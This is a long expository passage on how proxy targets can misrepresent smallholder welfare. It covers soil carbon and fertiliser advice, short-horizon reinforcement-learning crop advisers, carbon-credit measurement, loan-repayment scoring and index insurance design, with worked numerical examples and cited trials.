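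Soil carbon matters to the household mainly because it affects later harvests. *Maize yield responses to soil organic carbon under integrated soil fertility management* (Laub, Corbeels and colleagues, 2025), a second analysis of the same trials, compared long-term trends in carbon and yield under each treatment. When the effect of carbon was allowed to differ between sites, carbon trends explained 74 percent of the variation in yield trends. The link was not significant at the driest site, which had about 300 mm of rain a season.

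This correlation does not prove that carbon itself sustained the yields, because manure also supplies nutrients. The higher rate contained 324 kg of nitrogen a year, more than the mineral fertiliser did. But comparing plots at the same site is more informative than comparing farms, because the plots had the same weather and began with similar soil.

At three of the four sites, temperature and rainfall affected any single season's yield more than soil fertility did. A program that adjusts its advice after each harvest would therefore have trouble telling whether a poor yield came from worn-out soil or a dry year. Laub and colleagues also cite long-term African experiments in which yields increased while soil carbon fell, so rising yields don't guarantee that the soil is healthy.

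### What soil carbon is worth to a farm

An early version of the western Kenyan model, which Berazneva (2014), in *Agricultural productivity and soil carbon dynamics*, sets out equation by equation, connects these losses to farm profit. Each year, a farmer with one hectare of maize chooses how much nitrogen to apply and what share α of the crop residue to leave on the field. Soil carbon c, in tonnes per hectare, then changes as follows:

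cₜ₊₁ − cₜ = −0.11cₜ + 4.45αₜ^0.79

The soil loses 11 percent of its carbon each year and gains up to 4.45 tonnes from residue. Over the relevant range, more carbon raises the yield and lowers the amount of nitrogen worth buying. Leaving all the residue on the field costs the family $397 a year, because it could otherwise use the residue as feed or fuel. The farmer maximises the discounted sum of all future profits, and the table shows the steady state that the best plan eventually reaches.

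| Annual discount rate | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil carbon (t/ha) | 40.5 | 36.0 | 20.2 |
| Share of residue left on the field | 100% | 86% | 41% |
| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 70 | 80 | 130 |
| Maize yield (t/ha) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The more impatient farmer eventually buys more nitrogen and harvests less maize. These figures imply a yearly profit of more than $300 per hectare at a 5 percent discount rate and less than $100 at 15 percent.

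An adviser that maximised one season's profit would go further and recommend leaving no residue, because in the model residue helps only later crops. On a medium-fertility soil with 33 tonnes of carbon, the equations give a first-year profit of about $560 if the family removes all the residue and $165 if they leave it all. After five years of removal, carbon has fallen to 18 tonnes, the most profitable nitrogen rate has risen from 93 to 131 kg, and profit has dropped to about $210. A farm that left its residue would be earning about $240 by then.

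Each year's advice to remove the residue was the most profitable for that year. But at a 10 percent discount rate, following it indefinitely is worth roughly a quarter less than the best long-term plan, even if the family stops growing maize once it is no longer profitable.

The adviser could also account for future gains from soil carbon without simulating decades ahead. In the model, at a 10 percent discount rate, one more tonne of soil carbon is worth about $120 in future profit. If the adviser adds that amount to its one-season score for each tonne gained, leaving all the residue earns a credit of $534 at a cost of $397, and leaving most or all of it becomes the best choice. Berazneva and colleagues' later version values a tonne at between $95 and $168. These estimates include only the carbon's value to the farm, not any benefit to the climate.

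The cost of the residue is as important as the value of the carbon. Berazneva and Güereña found that western Kenyan families already leave about half of their residue on the soil and divide the rest equally between livestock feed and cooking fuel. An adviser that assumed residue was free would tell them to leave all of it on the soil, and some would then have to buy firewood or cut back on livestock.

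### Using no fertiliser also wears out the soil

The soil evidence does not support telling smallholders in general to use less fertiliser. Berazneva and Güereña report that western Kenyan farmers apply about 18 kg of fertiliser per hectare and harvest 1.7 tonnes of maize. Even the most patient farmer in the table uses 70 kg of nitrogen, and the best long-term plans more than double the yields farmers actually get.

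On depleted soil, fertiliser can also help rebuild soil carbon. A bigger crop has more roots and stover, which return carbon to the soil if they stay in the field. The 2014 model leaves out this benefit because it holds the amount of residue constant. The Kenyan trials could not test it fully either, since researchers removed all the stover after each harvest. They show that nitrogen alone does not protect soil carbon when the stover is removed, as is common on farms that need it for feed and fuel.

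Fertiliser's effect on soil carbon seems to depend on the soil's starting condition. Ling, Dungait and colleagues (2025), in *Soil organic carbon thresholds control fertilizer effects on carbon accrual in croplands*, link nitrogen's unpredictable effect on soil carbon to how much carbon the soil already holds. Where nutrients are scarce, *Impacts of inorganic and organic fertilization* ranks organic inputs first for raising soil carbon, organic and chemical fertiliser combined second, and chemical fertiliser alone last.

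For *Beyond Climate Change* (2026), Couëdel, Falconnier and colleagues ran 15 soil-crop models calibrated on long-term trials in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zimbabwe. They simulated 30 years without fertiliser or manure in two ways, resetting the soil to its original condition every year in one set of runs and carrying it over from year to year in the other. Without inputs, declining soil fertility reduced maize yields more than the tested changes in temperature, rainfall or carbon dioxide did. The advantage of combining 80 kg of mineral nitrogen per season with organic inputs grew over time.

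Most studies of how climate change will affect crops reset the soil each year, according to Couëdel and colleagues, so they miss this decline. Programs that learn crop management from one-season simulations miss it too.

### Rewards that end at the harvest

One way to limit environmental damage is to penalise fertiliser in the reward function. Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021), in *CropGym*, trained a program on simulated Dutch winter wheat with a reward that adds up over the season to:

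reward = extra grain − β × fertiliser applied

Extra grain is the yield above that of an unfertilised crop, and both quantities are in kilograms per hectare. A β of about 1 reflects what fertiliser costs a Dutch farmer, and a higher value adds a penalty for pollution. In tests with β at 10, the program scored higher than standard Dutch practice in three of four years.

This penalty treats every kilogram of fertiliser as equally harmful, whatever the soil. With β at 10, nitrogen is worth applying only while each extra kilogram adds at least 10 kg of grain. In most of the African countries that Ragasa and colleagues studied, maize gains less than that, so an adviser that copied the Dutch setting would usually recommend no nitrogen there, even where harvests are already depleting soil nutrients.

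A penalty on leached nitrogen, which water washes below the roots, is closer to the actual harm. In *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022) gave each kilogram of leached nitrate the same weight as a kilogram of crop, so the penalty was very small. In the Iowa simulations, leaching was about 0.1 kg per hectare under every policy they reported, so it had almost no effect on the score.

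In an artificial Florida case without irrigation, the trained policy and a standard schedule both used 80 kg of nitrogen, but 33 kg leached under the policy, compared with 65 kg under the schedule. The reduction in leaching added only about 3 points to the policy's score, while its heavier crop added 164. Leaching probably fell because the nitrogen timing that grows more maize also reduces leaching, so the result gives little reason to expect the policy to limit leaching when doing so would reduce yield.

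Neither reward includes the state of the soil after harvest. The training environment *CyclesGym* can carry that state over from one year to the next. In *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*, Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022) used it to train fertiliser policies for maize in Pennsylvania, with profit as the reward. A policy trained on single years earned $2,050 per hectare over one year, but when run for five years in a row it averaged $1,740 a year, compared with $2,030 for a policy trained on five-year runs.

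The one-season policy looked as good as any other in short tests, but in longer ones it cost the farm about $290 per hectare a year. It had probably learned to rely on nitrogen already in the soil, which it never had to replace. That supply runs down quickly. Unfertilised maize earned $740 in a single year but averaged only $380 a year over five.

Five years is still a short horizon for soil. In the earlier example, practice A has the larger total harvest after five seasons, so a program trained over that period would choose it. Longer training runs would help, but they are slow and hard to learn from. Solow and colleagues found that standard methods could not match a simple schedule of nitrogen and water over three seasons of jujube, a fruit tree. Their simulator, *WOFOSTGym*, tracks nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, but does not yet support choosing crop rotations. It may be more practical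 to add a value for the soil at the end of a short run, such as the $120 per tonne of carbon, than to simulate decades.

A longer horizon does not account for harm to other people, such as polluted water or the extra emissions per hectare calculated for Nigerian maize. The multi-year policies in Pennsylvania often applied substantially more nitrogen than local recommendations. *CyclesGym* lets developers set limits on leaching and emissions, and Turchetta and colleagues argue that limits are more principled than penalties because there is no obvious way to weigh nitrate against maize. They did not set such limits in these fertiliser experiments.

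### Soil carbon as a target

If yield and profit don't reflect the soil's condition, a developer might reward soil carbon directly. Carbon markets already do this by selling credits for carbon that farmers store. Priyanka, Charan and colleagues, some of whom work for the carbon-credit firm Boomitra, report in *Carbon Farming* (2026) that fewer than 1 percent of Indian farmers take part. They illustrate the country's potential with a gain of one tonne of carbon dioxide per hectare a year, or about 0.27 tonnes of carbon.

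A gain that small is hard to measure. Suppose soil samples from different parts of a field vary with a standard deviation of 6 tonnes of carbon per hectare. With ten samples on each of two visits, the measured change has a margin of error of about 5.3 tonnes, so the true gain would take about 19 years to exceed it. Even with 100 samples per visit, it would take six years.

Payment schemes can reward this error. If a scheme that took ten samples per visit paid for measured gains and ignored measured losses, it would credit a field whose carbon had not changed with an average gain of 1.1 tonnes, or about 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Digital soil maps cost less than sampling, but Berazneva and Güereña found that the maps available for Kenya did not capture local differences between plots well enough.

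Shallow sampling can also make compaction look like a gain in carbon. Carbon stock is carbon content multiplied by soil depth and density. At a content of 2 percent, the top 15 cm of a hectare contains 36 tonnes of carbon if the soil weighs 1.2 tonnes per cubic metre, and 39 tonnes if heavy traffic compacts it to 1.3. The field appears to have gained 3 tonnes although nobody added any carbon, and the compacted soil may be worse for roots. Measuring the carbon in a fixed weight of soil avoids this error.

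Surface measurements may also not reflect changes deeper in the soil. In the Kenyan trials, organic inputs changed the topsoil but did not change subsoil carbon stocks at three of the four sites. *Deep carbon in agricultural soils* (2026) explains that the conditions controlling how long carbon lasts at depth differ fundamentally from those near the surface. A farmer who stops ploughing leaves residue at the top instead of mixing it in, so a shallow sample could show a carbon gain even if the total in the soil profile had not changed.

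Even an accurate measurement of soil carbon can be a poor guide to household welfare. At the driest Kenyan site, carbon trends did not predict yield trends, so paying for carbon there might reward work that does little for the harvest. A family could also raise carbon on an enrolled field by moving manure from its other fields, which would then lose fertility. The carbon gain may also be temporary, which *Dynamic Stability of Soil Carbon* identifies as one of the concerns about soil carbon in these markets.

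The most profitable plan for a farm sometimes reduces soil carbon. In Berazneva's 2014 simulations, profit-maximising management over 25 years stores 58 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare on depleted soil but releases 69 tonnes from fertile soil. A scheme that paid only for gains in soil carbon would reward the farm on depleted soil and offer nothing to a family that had kept its land fertile and planned to keep it that way. Paying that family to maintain its soil carbon would be fairer, but the buyer would then have to estimate how much carbon the field would have lost without the payment.

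## Using loan repayment as a target

Farmers in Malawi could not afford everything recommended based on their soil tests, and a family that is short of food this season may have to wear out its land. A loan could help in both cases. Lenders usually choose borrowers by predicting who will repay, and they count a loan as a success if it is repaid. For a lender that also wants to help farmers, repayment is a proxy target.

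### What a credit score leaves out

A credit model is trained on past loans labelled as repaid or defaulted. Its score estimates P(R = 1 | x), where R is 1 if the borrower repays and x is what the lender knows about the applicant, such as farm size and earlier sales.

The expected benefit of the loan is E[Y₁ − Y₀ | x], where Y₁ is what the household would have with the loan, after any repayment, and Y₀ is what it would have without it. Repayment instead depends mainly on whether the household has money when the loan falls due. A farmer whose son earns a salary can repay even if the fertiliser did nothing for the crop. A family with no other income may gain a great deal from the fertiliser in most years but default in a year when the rain fails.

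Borrowers may sell goats to repay a loan, as in the earlier example, or they may take on new debt. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), an ethnography of credit scoring in Nairobi, reports that some Kenyans refinance digital loans by borrowing elsewhere. The first lender then records a success, although the borrower is still in debt.

A borrower's gain from a loan is much harder to measure than repayment. Lenders record repayment anyway, and about 280 loans are enough to estimate a repayment rate of 93 percent to within 3 percentage points. To measure the gain, a lender has to survey both borrowers and similar applicants who did not get a loan. If household incomes have a standard deviation of 300, a study needs about 880 households in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gain of 40. To detect that gain separately for several types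 of borrower, it needs that many households of each type in each group.

### Three applicants for the same loan

Suppose an applicant asks for a loan of 100 at 10 percent interest. The lender receives 110 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected profit is 110p − 100, which is positive when p is above about 0.91.

| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Lender's expected profit | Borrower's expected gain |
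|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 6.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | −1.0 | 60 |
| C | 0.93 | 2.3 | 40 |

A lender with enough money for two loans maximises its expected profit by choosing A and C. It expects to earn 9.0, and the borrowers gain 40. If it instead maximised the borrowers' gain while still breaking even, it would choose B and C. It would then expect to earn 1.3, and the borrowers would gain 100. The probabilities are correct in both cases, so a more accurate credit score would not change the profit-maximising choice.

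If the lender has enough money for all three, it can lend to B as well as A and C. The expected loss on B is only 1.0, which the interest from A covers. Alternatively, the lender could charge B 11.1 percent to break even, as long as the higher rate does not cause more defaults.

Here the ranking by repayment is the exact reverse of the ranking by gain. The two rankings may be closer for real applicants, since a loan that raises a farmer's income also makes it easier to repay. The difference depends on the borrowers and the loan, and several trials offer evidence about it.

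### West Bengal: equal repayment, unequal gains

*Decentralized Targeting of Agricultural Credit Programs* (Maitra, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing borrowers in 48 villages of West Bengal, India, between 2010 and 2013. In 24 villages, the researchers picked a local trader at random to act as the lender's agent. In the other 24, the village council nominated respected residents, and the researchers picked one of them. These appointees were often involved in local politics.

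Each agent recommended 30 residents with no more than 1.5 acres of land, and ten of them, chosen by lottery, received loan offers. The first loans were for 2,000 rupees (about $40) at 6 percent interest for four months, a term that suited the potato season. Borrowers who repaid could take a larger loan next time.

Both types of agent had the same contract. They put down a deposit for each borrower, earned 75 percent of the interest borrowers paid, and lost the job if more than half of them defaulted. Their pay therefore depended on lending and repayment, not on farm incomes.

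Borrowers repaid 93 percent of loans on time under both schemes. The table shows the effect of the loan offer, which the researchers measured by comparing lottery winners with other farmers the same agent had recommended. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Trader as agent | Political appointee as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing for farming (rupees) | +2,770 | +2,817 |
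| Land planted with potatoes | +28% | +23% |
| Potato harvest | +26% | +24% |
| Cost of growing an acre of potatoes | −6% | +1%* |
| Profit from the four main crops | +28% | +4%* |

A lender judging by repayment or an agronomist judging by the harvest would have rated the schemes equal, but only the traders' borrowers clearly earned more. The margin of error for the appointees' borrowers runs from a 16 percent loss to a 24 percent gain, so they may have gained something too. The difference between the schemes is statistically significant for farm profit, but the evidence of a difference in total household income is weaker.

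Maitra and colleagues estimated each farmer's ability from the area planted with potatoes over three years and found that the traders had recommended abler farmers, which suggests that traders know who farms well. But this accounts for at most 10 to 15 percent of the difference in gains, and it doesn't explain why costs per acre fell in one scheme and not in the other.

Maitra and colleagues propose that the two types of agent treated borrowers differently after the loans went out. A trader earns more when farmers have more potatoes to sell, and so has a reason to give them advice that lowers their costs. An appointee gains nothing from a bigger harvest but loses standing if borrowers default. On this account, appointees pressed farmers to protect the crop with costly inputs such as pesticide, which made repayment more likely but used up the extra income.

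To test this, the researchers built a model of both kinds of agent and checked its predictions about planting, harvests, repayment and how often agents talked to farmers. The conversations provided the clearest evidence. Appointees spoke most with the farmers in the lowest ability group, who seldom grew potatoes and presumably worried them most. In the three days before each survey, the loan led to 1.7 extra conversations about farming with these farmers and 0.1 with the ablest. Traders talked more with the ablest borrowers. Costs also rose where appointees talked to farmers most, by about 7,600 rupees per acre in the lowest group, compared with an average cost of 47,500.

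The evidence on pesticide fits less well. Appointees' borrowers used no more pesticide than the comparison farmers. But their families worked more hours on the potatoes, and the increase was about twice as large as under the traders. Extra labour could be another burdensome way to protect the crop, but the data on hours do not show whether agents asked for it.

Maitra and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible. Costs per acre fell under traders and barely changed on average under appointees, so the traders' advice could explain most of the gap even if the appointees' pressure did little. Traders may also have chosen farmers who were better at using advice, which a measure based on planted area could miss. However, the result held when the researchers also let farmers differ in business skill and access to credit.

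The trial is strong evidence that equal repayment can go with unequal gains. It is weaker evidence that pursuing repayment caused the difference, because the traders' contract also rewarded repayment and their borrowers did well. It seems to have helped that the traders also had an interest in the size of the harvest, which happened to match the farmers' own.

### When the score mistakes bad luck for bad risk

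Credit scores can also fail to predict repayment accurately. De Roux (2021), in *Exogenous Shocks, Credit Reports and Access to Credit*, combined data on loans to Colombian coffee growers with records from nearly 1,200 rainfall stations. The loans came from the state-owned Banco Agrario, which held 97 percent of formal farm loans to the country's small farmers in 2013. Too much rain makes coffee trees less productive, but only for one harvest.

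For each quarter of excessive rain in a loan's first year, the chance that the grower fell 30 days behind on payments rose by 0.4 percentage points, or 3 percent of the average. Credit scores fell, and the chance that the bank refused the grower's next application rose by 0.8 percentage points, or 7.5 percent of the average. Scores stayed lower and refusals stayed more frequent for at least five years.

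Farm income recovered much sooner, after about a year and a half. Repayment of long-term loans was lower in the second and third years after the rain, improved in the fourth and was back to normal in the fifth. Some early refusals may therefore have been justified, but by the fifth year the bank was still turning away growers who would probably have repaid.

Each effect is small, and the evidence on recovery is weaker than the rest. The income figures come from a single agricultural census, which does not track the same farms over time, and growers with long-term loans may differ from other borrowers.

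A default is weaker evidence that a farmer is risky if it happens in a very wet year, and a score that ignores the weather misses this. Suppose 80 percent of farmers are reliable and 20 percent are risky. Reliable farmers default 2 percent of the time in a normal year and 20 percent of the time in a very wet one. For risky farmers, the rates are 20 and 40 percent. A farmer who defaults in a normal year then has a 29 percent chance of being reliable, while one who defaults in a wet year has a 67 percent chance. If one year in five is wet, a score that ignores the weather gives both farmers a 48 percent chance.

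This fault in the prediction loses the lender good customers, so a lender that cared only about profit would want to correct it. De Roux suggests adding weather records to the score, letting repayments vary with the weather, or insuring the farmers. These changes would help growers without altering the lender's objective. But a profit-maximising lender would not prefer B to A, however much weather data it had.

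### What selecting for profit does to access

Better prediction can widen the gap between the lender's interest and the applicants'. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava et al., 2026) uses data from lenders in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia that had approved some microcredit applicants at random. Unlike ordinary loan records, these data show how applicants perform when the lender has not picked them.

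Two of the three lenders could have raised their average profit margin per loan by 7 to 9 percentage points if they had used machine learning to select borrowers. This would have excluded more women and more lower-income households. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether it would also have lowered borrowers' incomes.

Athey and colleagues then required the model to choose among applicants within each fifth of the income distribution, so that the mix of richer and poorer borrowers stayed roughly the same. This cut the increase in profit by about half, so a lender could keep the other half without shifting its loans towards richer households. However, a rule about income does not guarantee that women keep their share of loans.

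Losing access to a loan reduces welfare only if the loan would have helped. None of the seven microcredit studies in a review by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, found a significant average effect on household income. Some borrowers may still gain while others lose, which is a reason to look for the ones who gain. However, small average effects make those borrowers difficult to identify.

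### Ghana: fertiliser on credit that came too late

A lender can also select good borrowers and then fail to give them a useful loan. Karlan, Lambon-Quayefio and colleagues (2025), in *Access to Digital Credit for Smallholder Farmers*, studied a product from Farmerline, a Ghanaian company that supplies inputs such as fertiliser and insecticide on credit. Its algorithm scored applicants, mostly cocoa farmers, on their farm, past production and crop sales, and approved 62 percent of them. The researchers then randomly assigned 917 approved farmers to receive loans of up to $75 and 455 to receive none.

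The offer raised spending on inputs by an estimated 11 percent, though the margin of error ran from a 1 percent fall to a 24 percent rise. It had no clear effect on harvests, sales or profits, and the results ruled out an average profit gain above 15 percent. Meanwhile, 77 percent of borrowers had repaid in full by the final survey, and many of the others were still paying.

Delivery was the main problem. Only 59 percent of farmers in the loan group received a loan, and so did 17 percent of the comparison group, in some cases because local agents gave absent farmers' inputs to whoever was there. Dividing the upper limit of 15 percent by this 42-point difference, as explained earlier for chatbots, gives an upper limit of about 35 percent for farmers who received a loan because of the offer. The trial therefore does not rule out a sizeable benefit to actual borrowers.

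Just over a quarter of the loans arrived within the promised 30 days, and most of the rest missed the best time to apply the inputs. Farmers whose inputs came on time had harvests and sales at least 29 percent higher than the comparison group, relative to the average before the trial. Their profits were an estimated 31 percent higher, with an error range of −17 to +80 percent. However, timely delivery was not random. Some of these farmers were in closer touch with the local agent, and people who chase a delivery may also manage their farms better.

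Even so, the explanation is plausible, because late fertiliser does little for a crop. VoxDev's *Can digital credit unlock investment in smallholder farms?* (2026), based on an interview with Lambon-Quayefio, adds that a typical farmer needs about 500 cedis at planting, more than the loan's limit of 350. A model trained on repayment would not reveal either problem if farmers repaid from other income. It would count a loan as a success even if the fertiliser came after the rains, and nothing in the lender's own data would show that its deliveries needed fixing.

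### Scoring applicants by what they gain

The most direct attempt to replace repayment as the only target comes from Nigeria. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with a company that lends through a phone app. The company ignored its credit score for half of the applicants and approved almost all of them. It applied its usual cut-off to the other half.

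The first loans averaged about $15 for 28 days, at interest of 15 to 22 percent a month. The researchers surveyed 1,618 applicants about three months after they signed up. Among applicants the score would have rejected, automatic approval raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mainly by reducing symptoms of depression. The trial ruled out large effects on income and spending in either direction.

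Applicants with low credit scores seemed to gain more than those with high ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, screening by credit score excluded the people whom the loan helped most. Low scores still had some meaning, since 23 percent of all borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once.

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* uses the same data to build a second score. The 2023 paper trains one model to predict the profit on each customer from the ordinary credit score, and another to predict how much a loan changes the customer's well-being. The second model is possible only because the company approved some people at random. The lender then approves an applicant if

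(1 − α) × predicted profit + α × predicted gain in well-being ≥ 0

The weight α runs from 0, where only profit counts, to 1, where only well-being counts. In the earlier example, where both quantities are in money, B qualifies once α reaches about 0.016. If well-being is measured by a survey index instead, α has no natural value, and someone has to decide how much profit a gain in a customer's well-being is worth.

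With α at 0.1, the paper estimates that the lender would give up 0.1 percent of its profit and raise average customer welfare by 11 percent. Giving up 1 percent of profit would raise welfare by about 61 percent. These welfare percentages are hard to interpret because the average effect on well-being was slightly negative under the profit-maximising rule, and even a small change from a baseline near zero can be a large percentage.

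The small cost to the lender is easier to believe, because lending to applicants just below a profit-maximising cut-off loses almost nothing per loan. Suppose applicants are evenly spread, with ten for every unit of expected profit. Lowering the cut-off from 0 to −1 admits ten more people at a total cost of 5. Lowering it to −2 admits twenty in total at a cost of 20, so doubling the number admitted quadruples the cost. In the Nigerian data, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 cut profit by 27 percent.

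Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* describes a high welfare score as a sign that the customer is more likely to repay. The results suggest the opposite, since predicted welfare gains were concentrated among people with low credit scores. If welfare gains and likelihood of repayment rose together, a welfare score would add little to a credit score.

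These scores are not ready for use in farm lending. Most people in the trial were salaried or ran a business, a third lived in Lagos, and the three-month follow-up was too short to include a harvest. Well-being is part of household welfare, but a family can feel relieved three months after borrowing and still lose money over the season. A farm lender could still copy the method by approving a small share of applicants at random and surveying them and similar applicants after the harvest.

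### If the loans go unpaid

Lenders can answer that a loan service soon closes if borrowers don't repay, and then nobody gains. In *Credit Access, Demand, and Repayment among Smallholder Farmers in Nigeria* (2025), Ambler, Balana and colleagues followed 286 farmers who took input loans from the company Crop2Cash. More than a year after repayments began, only 38 percent had repaid in full and 27 percent had paid nothing. The company had told the researchers that 80 to 90 percent of borrowers usually repaid on time.

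Farmers in the study's control group owed 230,000 naira on a loan of 200,000 and had repaid about 121,500 on average. A lender that started with 100 loans and recovered so little could fund only 61 loans the next time and 37 the time after. Its later customers would lose far more than the first group gained from easy terms.

Ambler and colleagues suggest stricter eligibility rules. Compared with farmers who had paid nothing, those who had cleared their debt had more land (1.42 hectares versus 0.95), more schooling and nearly twice the crop sales. Selecting borrowers by these features would probably raise repayment, but it would also direct loans to better-off farmers, and the study did not measure which group gained more from borrowing.

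The lenders' argument is sound, but it justifies requiring a minimum level of repayment that covers costs, not maximizing repayment. That minimum depends on costs that the three-applicant example left out. If each loan costs 3 to run, lending to all three applicants loses 1.0 instead of earning 8.0. The lender would then need a slightly higher interest rate or a small subsidy to keep serving B.

Even the successful West Bengal scheme, which made its loans with money from a research grant, probably did not cover its costs. If the borrowers who missed the deadline never paid anything, then at 93 percent repayment and 6 percent interest the lender got back 98.6 rupees for every 100 lent, and paid 4.2 of that to the agent as commission. On average loans of about 4,600 rupees three times a year, the shortfall would be roughly 770 rupees per borrower, not counting the lender's own running costs.

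That shortfall in the traders' scheme came with about 2,400 rupees a year of extra farm profit for each household offered a loan, so a government might reasonably decide to cover it. A similar shortfall in the appointees' scheme brought no clear gain. The government could not tell from repayment figures alone which scheme deserved the subsidy.

Adding a second goal can still go wrong if busy staff have to pursue it. Karlan, Osman and Zinman, in *Dangers of a Double-Bottom Line*, studied two Philippine lenders that trained randomly chosen loan officers to reach poorer clients using a poverty questionnaire. The training brought in no more poor applicants, and the loans performed worse. The researchers suspect that it confused the officers and made it harder for them to manage their tasks. Software can combine two scores without that difficulty, but the lender still depends on staff to find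 applicants and collect payments.

Some improvements in repayment do not require excluding anyone. Crop2Cash's collections peaked in May 2024, after the dry-season harvest, and had almost stopped by July. Farmers then repaid a significant part of the debt between November and March, after the next harvest. Some farmers whom a score would label as defaulters in July may only have been waiting for that harvest. Ambler and colleagues recommend collecting when farmers have crops to sell and deferring payments while they are planting.

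## Designing an insurance index around the farmer's losses

Some Colombian coffee growers lost access to credit for years after a spell of heavy rain. An insurance payout after the rain could have paid their loan instalments, but an index policy does this only if it pays out in the years when the farmer loses income. Designers often choose the index that best fits past losses. That fit is a proxy target that leaves out the premium and how much worse a loss the policy doesn't cover is for a family that is already poor.

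### From weather records to a premium

The designer starts with records that pair past weather with harvests or losses in the same places, then chooses an index, such as seasonal rainfall, greenness measured by satellite, or a simulation of whether the crop got enough water. The designer then sets a trigger (the value at which payments start) and a payout schedule, such as the sliding scale between 300 and 100 mm of rain described earlier. The premium is the average payout plus a loading for the insurer's costs, reserves and profit.

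A hypothetical policy that pays 80 in one year out of five has an average payout of 16 a year, so a 25 percent loading makes the premium 20. If the designer moves the trigger so that the policy pays in one year out of four, it should cover more bad years, but the premium rises to 25.

Part of the loading protects the insurer against a year of heavy claims. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) gives a formula for the number of customers an insurer needs to stay solvent. For the policy above, an insurer needs about 350 customers with independent payouts to keep the chance that claims exceed premiums below 1 percent. With half the loading, it needs about 1,400. Payouts to farmers in one district are far from independent because they share the same droughts, so the insurer needs a higher loading or outside backing. But raising the price does not always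 make the insurer safer, because it also drives customers away.

Short records make it hard to know how good an index is. In 34 years, a loss that happens one year in five will occur about seven times. If the index would have triggered in six of those seven years, its true success rate could be from 42 percent to nearly 100 percent.

### When the index and the farm disagree

Basis risk can leave a farmer unpaid after a loss, for example because pests caused the damage or because rain fell on the weather station but not on the farm. It can also result in a payout after a good harvest, which every farmer pays for through the premium.

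Suppose a family earns 200 in a normal year, loses 100 of it one year in five, and can buy the policy above. The index also triggers one year in five, though not always in the same years. The table compares an index that triggers in 60 percent of loss years with one that triggers in 90 percent.

| Kind of year | Chance, 60% index | Chance, 90% index | Income without cover | Income with cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
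| Loss, policy pays | 12% | 18% | 100 | 160 |
| Loss, policy does not pay | 8% | 2% | 100 | 80 |
| No loss, policy pays | 8% | 2% | 200 | 260 |
| No loss, policy does not pay | 72% | 78% | 200 | 180 |

With logarithmic utility, the family's certainty equivalent is 174.1 without insurance. The 60 percent index lowers it to 171.3 and cuts income in the worst year from 100 to 80. The 90 percent index raises it to 174.7. Income in the worst year is still 80, but such a year comes once in 50 years on average instead of about once in 12.

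The family breaks even when the index triggers in about 85 percent of loss years. Triggering in six of seven loss years would be just above that rate, but seven loss years are too few to rule out that the index leaves the family worse off.

Price matters as much as accuracy in this example. A perfect index would raise the certainty equivalent only to 175.8, because the premium exceeds the average annual payout by 4. At a premium of 16, with no loading, even the 60 percent index would raise the certainty equivalent to 175.4.

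Clarke (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, uses the same four kinds of year to show that refusing index insurance can be rational for farmers who strongly dislike risk. An index policy makes the worst possible outcome worse, so someone who cares only about that outcome will not buy it at any price above zero. Clarke uses this to explain why the most risk-averse farmers in several studies were the least likely to buy index cover, although ordinary insurance should appeal to them most. Researchers had previously attributed this pattern to distrust, poor understanding or lack of cash.

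When risk aversion is less extreme, insurance can help or hurt. In the example, a family that doesn't mind risk loses 4 a year by buying the 90 percent policy. A family for whom an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much at an income of 100 as at 200 gains about 17. If the ratio is 33,000, the family loses about 6. That ratio is very high, but a family that needs 90 to eat, and whose income never falls below 100 without insurance, might well behave this way.

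The working-paper version, Clarke (2011), applied the theory to maize yields and weather-index payouts from a developing country. No risk-averse farmer should have bought the cover if it cost more than 1.75 times the average payout. Unsubsidised rainfall policies in India cost at least that much in every case for which Clarke had a calculation, so the farmers who declined them may have made the choice a good adviser would have recommended.

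Distrust and lack of cash may still matter. Innovations for Poverty Action (2026) reports that lower basis risk can increase both farmers' trust in insurance and their uptake of it, so the explanations may overlap. Clarke's result also depends on the loading. When the premium equals the average payout and the index carries some information about losses, a risk-averse farmer should buy some cover, but never enough to replace the whole loss.

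Sales are therefore a poor measure of a policy's value. In *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance*, Harrison, Ng and colleagues (2016) conclude that the factors that increase take-up differ from those that increase welfare. A programme judged by the number of farmers insured could succeed by persuading cautious families to buy cover they had good reason to refuse.

### What designers try to minimise

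The usual statistical goal is to minimize the mean squared error, E[(S − Y)²], where S is the farmer's loss and Y is the payout. This treats a payout that is 50 too low as equally bad as one that is 50 too high.

Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, let the designer weight the two errors differently. They argue that underpayment leaves customers unprotected and may put them off renewing, while overpayment raises premiums and strains the insurer. If a is the weight on underpayment, between 0 and 1, the quantity to minimise is the average of:

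a² × (underpayment)² + (1 − a)² × (overpayment)²

The best payout for each value of the index is then an expectile of the loss, a kind of average that gives more weight to large losses when a is above one half. With equal weights, it is the ordinary average.

Another approach is to choose the payout that maximises the family's expected utility after it pays the premium. The table applies each target to the example, changing only how much the policy pays when it triggers.

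| What the designer aims for | Payout, 60% index | Payout, 90% index |
|---|---|---|
| Least squared error | 60 | 90 |
| Least squared error, underpayment weighted four times as heavily | 86 | 97 |
| Highest expected utility, no loading | 53 | 88 |
| Highest expected utility, 25% loading | 11 | 43 |

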